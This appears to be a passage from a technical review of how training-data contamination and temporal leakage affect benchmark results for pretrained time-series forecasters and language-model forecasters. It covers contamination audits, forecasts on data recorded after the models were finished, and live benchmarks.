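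Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, use a model's behaviour to test whether it was pretrained on a given dataset. A low error alone is weak evidence, because a model can forecast a smooth seasonal series well without having trained on it. They therefore train the model a little further on the dataset and divide the relative fall in its error by the distance its weights move. If the error falls by 30 per cent while the weights move by 0.5, the ratio is 0.6. A reference model whose weights move by 1.5 for the same fall has a ratio of 0.2. A ratio well above those of the reference models suggests that the dataset was in the pretraining data.

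This method detected overlap better than ten others that Li and colleagues adapted from research on language models. But they checked the results against the developers' documentation, so the comparison shows only how well the method finds overlap that developers disclosed. The documentation implied that, of 137 datasets, 12 overlapped with the training data of TimesFM 2.0, a forecaster from Google, 19 with that of Chronos, and 132 with that of the first version of Moirai, from Salesforce. The 137 datasets included a collection meant for pretraining, so these counts overstate how much of a typical benchmark the models have trained on.

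### How much does overlap lower the error?

A model can also benefit from data related to the test series. Meyer and colleagues trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and tested it on the S&P 500, which was not among them. In one version the data for the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they ran to the end of 2020. Up to 1 May 2020, a period that includes the pandemic crash, the version with the later data had a mean absolute error of about 190 points, against 217 for the other, because it had learned the shape of the crash from the seven indices. After that the two versions' errors were practically equal.

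This kind of leakage can affect private data too. If a company tests a pretrained forecaster on its own unpublished gas readings from 2021, those readings can't have been in the training collection, but the collection may include data from a nearby public station that recorded the same pollution on the same days.

In *GIFT-Eval* (2024), the original Moirai models, whose training data included earlier parts of some test series, beat versions retrained without the overlapping data on most of the affected datasets. The advantage grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

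Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* that contamination had at most a small effect for released Chronos models. The Chronos collection contains daily rainfall from one group of American gauges but not from others in the same national network. The researchers checked 299 test windows from 2010–2014 value by value against the released training files, then compared them with 300 windows from the other gauges over the same years.

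The Chronos models did slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on. Five models from other families, whose listed training data included no rain gauges, also did worse on those gauges, so they were probably harder to predict. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that having trained on a gauge reduced a model's loss by at most 5 to 6 per cent. The loss here is higher when the model gave less probability to the rainfall that occurred. The design could reliably detect only a true advantage of 11.5 per cent or more.

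A second experiment suggests why the effect is small. The researchers planted copies of rainfall windows in new training data and counted how many times a model had to train on a window before its predictions for that window noticeably improved. The smaller of the two Chronos models tested needed about 20 repetitions, and a small Moirai model showed no effect after 320. Ordinary pretraining covers each day of these records about once. However, two TimesFM models reacted after about ten repetitions, and also reacted to series that only resembled the test window, so the Chronos result may not apply to them.

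Comparing a model's error before and after its release would have been misleading, because rainfall from June 2024 onwards was easier to predict than rainfall from 2010–2014. The gap was about twice the difference between the two groups of gauges. A simple statistic computed without any forecasting model was enough to distinguish the two periods.

### Thirteen forecasters on data from 2026

A more direct remedy is to test only on data recorded after the models were finished. Meyer and colleagues propose that every test value be later than the newest training value of any model in the comparison. Moghadasi and Ghaderi set out to build such a test in September 2026. All forecasts start on 1 January 2026, and anyone can download the series again from five public sources.

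They compared four classical methods, three models fitted to each dataset and six pretrained models. The forecasts cover 48 hours for hourly series, 14 days for daily, 13 weeks for weekly and eight months for monthly. The table gives the lowest average MASE in each class of method.

| Group | Series | Classical | Fitted to the dataset | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
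| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi judge the methods by their average rank across series. Pretrained models ranked first in five of the seven groups. Theta, a classical method that combines a long-run trend with a smoothed average of recent values, ranked first on electricity, but its lead over the best pretrained models was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, no method differed significantly from any other, including the one that repeats last week's value.

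The pretrained models' forecast ranges were also too narrow. On average, their 80 per cent ranges contained the outcome less than 80 per cent of the time, and the figure for Moirai 2.0 was 71 per cent. Theta's ranges contained it in 89 per cent of cases. Someone who uses the forecast range to set a reserve could therefore do worse with the more accurate model.

### Were the models older than the test data?

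Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six pretrained models were public before 1 January 2026, so no test value existed when their developers trained them. Chronos-2 came out in October 2025, according to Nicolaysen. But Google Research's announcement of TimesFM-3, another of the six, is dated 31 August 2026, when almost every value that the model had to forecast already existed.

The test of TimesFM-3 therefore uses unseen data only if its developers have described their training data correctly. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the page that accompanies the released model, lists Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, a pretraining collection released with GIFT-Eval, and synthetic data. The page gives no end date for the GIFT-Eval collection, but GIFT-Eval dates from 2024. By this account, the training data end well before the test period.

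The main result doesn't depend on TimesFM-3. The previous version, TimesFM 2.5, had almost the same errors on page views (0.695 on the daily series, against 0.689 for TimesFM-3). Judging by the published ranks, a pretrained model would still have come first in the same five groups without TimesFM-3.

### Does familiarity with a subject survive a later window?

The pretrained models' advantage over classical methods was largest on page views, at 17 to 28 per cent, against about 12 per cent on weather and air quality. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that neither the strength of the seasonal cycle nor the irregularity of the series explained this pattern. They noted that page views make up most of the TimesFM training collection. A model trained on years of page views has learned how interest in a topic typically rises and fades, which still helps it forecast page views in 2026, even though it trained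 on none of the 2026 values.

To test this, they ranked the six pretrained models on every series and compared the average rank of the two TimesFM models with that of the three Chronos models. All six forecast the same series, so a series that is easy for every model gives no family an advantage. TimesFM was better by 0.53 of a rank on the 1,500 page-view series and by 0.09 on the other 754. A gap that large between the two margins would almost never arise by chance if TimesFM's advantage were the same on both kinds of series.

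The effect is small, however. The reported effect size means that if we pair a random page-view series with a random other series, TimesFM's lead is larger on the page-view series about 56 per cent of the time. A figure of 50 per cent would mean no difference.

Results for the separate groups weaken the argument further. Based on the published average ranks among all thirteen methods, the TimesFM models lead the Chronos models by the following margins.

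| Group | TimesFM's lead in average rank |
|---|---|
| Page views, daily | 1.29 |
| Page views, weekly | 0.91 |
| Exchange rates | 0.55 |
| Air quality | 0.40 |
| Page views, monthly | 0.30 |
| Electricity | 0.21 |
| Weather | −0.20 |

If familiarity with page views explained the lead, it should also help on the monthly series, since the TimesFM collection includes monthly page views. But the lead on the monthly series is smaller than on air quality or exchange rates. The differences between these smaller leads may be noise, especially for exchange rates, which have only 29 series.

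Sampling rate is another possible explanation. Of the 754 series used for comparison, 725 are hourly, while all the page-view series are daily, weekly or monthly. TimesFM may be better than Chronos on series sampled less often, whatever they measure. The two model families also differ in design, and two of the three Chronos models belong to an older generation.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also don't say what the Chronos collection contained. If it included page views too, the comparison is between models trained on more and fewer of them. On daily page views, Chronos-2 had a 21 per cent lower error than the best classical method, and the best TimesFM model had a 26 per cent lower error. Most of the pretrained models' advantage on this group therefore doesn't depend on the TimesFM collection.

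The largest gain, 28 per cent on weekly page views, is also partly due to weak classical baselines. Searching for a yearly cycle in weekly data took too much memory, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran the classical methods on that group without a seasonal cycle. A small neural network fitted to the same data was 20 per cent better than the best classical method, and the pretrained models improved on that network by 11 per cent.

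They call the finding an association, which seems right. A decisive test would be to train the same network twice, with and without page views, and score both versions on the 2026 data. Until someone does that, familiarity is a plausible explanation for part of the lead on daily and weekly page views.

Whether this counts as a flaw depends on what the reader wants to forecast. Yang and colleagues point out that learning about a domain is the purpose of pretraining. Someone forecasting page views can accept the score as it stands, but an engineer forecasting a ship's fuel flow should give it little weight, because few public archives contain similar data. A test on the engineer's own recent records would be more informative, and it needs no access to the developer's data.

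### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

Once researchers publish a test set drawn from after a model's release, the next generation of models may train on it, as Zhao and colleagues note. They propose stress tests that would alter the series in ways no model has trained on, but a model that has memorised the original series might still give the right answer if the test changes only the inputs.

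A live benchmark collects forecasts before the outcomes exist. This also prevents researchers from choosing datasets or settings after seeing which ones favour their model.

Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, set up such a benchmark in March 2026. It uses counts of new issues, proposed changes, code uploads and stars for 400 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At each forecast origin, the models receive the history so far and forecast, for example, the next 24 hours or 7 days. The benchmark scores the forecasts as the counts come in, and the next origin follows when that period is over.

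In the first results, up to 12 February 2026, the four pretrained models took the top four places. Their median MASE was 0.61 to 0.79 times that of a forecast of zero. The classical methods and simple references had median MASEs 1.27 to 4.74 times that of the zero forecast, which suggests that many of these series are close to zero most of the time. A model can do well here partly by predicting values close to zero.

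The schedule allows at most about six forecast origins for each type of series by that date. The first monthly forecasts start on 1 October 2025, more than two weeks before the first public report on Chronos-2. So at least the first Chronos-2 forecast was probably made later and backdated, although the model's training data could hardly have included the outcome.

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers more subjects, with 17 datasets that include river flow, air quality, bicycle hire and page views. Its first results run from 1 June to 1 July 2026 and count only ten of the datasets, because the data feeds for the other seven had gaps.

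Pretrained models again mostly beat the classical ones. When scored on the full predicted distribution, though, the pretrained models ranked in nearly the reverse of their order on three fixed benchmarks. Chronos-2, first on all three, fell to near the bottom of the pretrained models, and Moirai 2.0 came first. The score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower when a forecast puts more probability close to the outcome and equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single number. Wen and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks don't show how well models cope with changing data.

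Other results make this reversal doubtful. TimesFM 2.5 had the best average rank for RMSE in the same table, but on CRPS it ranked behind ARIMA, a classical method. On Impermanent it had the best CRPS rank by a wide margin. In LiveHouse-TS's weekly tables for the four weeks from 29 June, the lead on CRPS shifts among Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and two other models that ranked poorly in June. The order may really have changed within weeks, but a fault in how the software read these models' predicted distributions could produce the same pattern.

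Live tests are also slow, because a comparison over a full year takes a year. Models join at different times too, which can make their averages misleading. Suppose model A has an average error of 8 from January to June and 12 from July to December, because the second half was harder. Model B joins in July and has an average error of 11 through December. A's average for the year is 10, so B looks worse, although B had the lower average error over the months they shared. Wen and colleagues score each model only on outcomes from after it joined, and compare models over a common day, week or month, or in pairs on the forecasts both have made.

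A model can still have an advantage on a live benchmark if it was pretrained on the same kind of data. LiveHouse-TS, for example, includes Wikipedia page views, which could favor a model trained mostly on page views.

### Language models asked about past events

Researchers also test language models by asking them to "forecast" events that have already happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes ways in which the outcome can leak even if the model never trained on it. If someone writes the questions from later news reports, companies that have since closed will appear in fewer of them, so the choice of questions hints at the outcome. A search tool limited to old pages may still rank an article highly only because of what happened afterwards. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) examined the usual check for memorised outcomes,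 which compares a model's scores before and after the date its training data end. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after that date, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, the pattern that the check treats as leakage. The likely reason is that a model knows more about the world just after its training data end than it does months later. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores from one such test can't separate this effect from memorised answers, however many questions it contains. Separating them takes outside information, such as a sudden jump in error exactly at a known training cutoff, or a second model whose training data end before the events. Even partial leakage can greatly reduce the measured error. If it moves a forecast from 40 to 70 per cent for an event that happened, the squared error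 falls from 0.36 to 0.09, three quarters of the reduction that full knowledge of the outcome would give.
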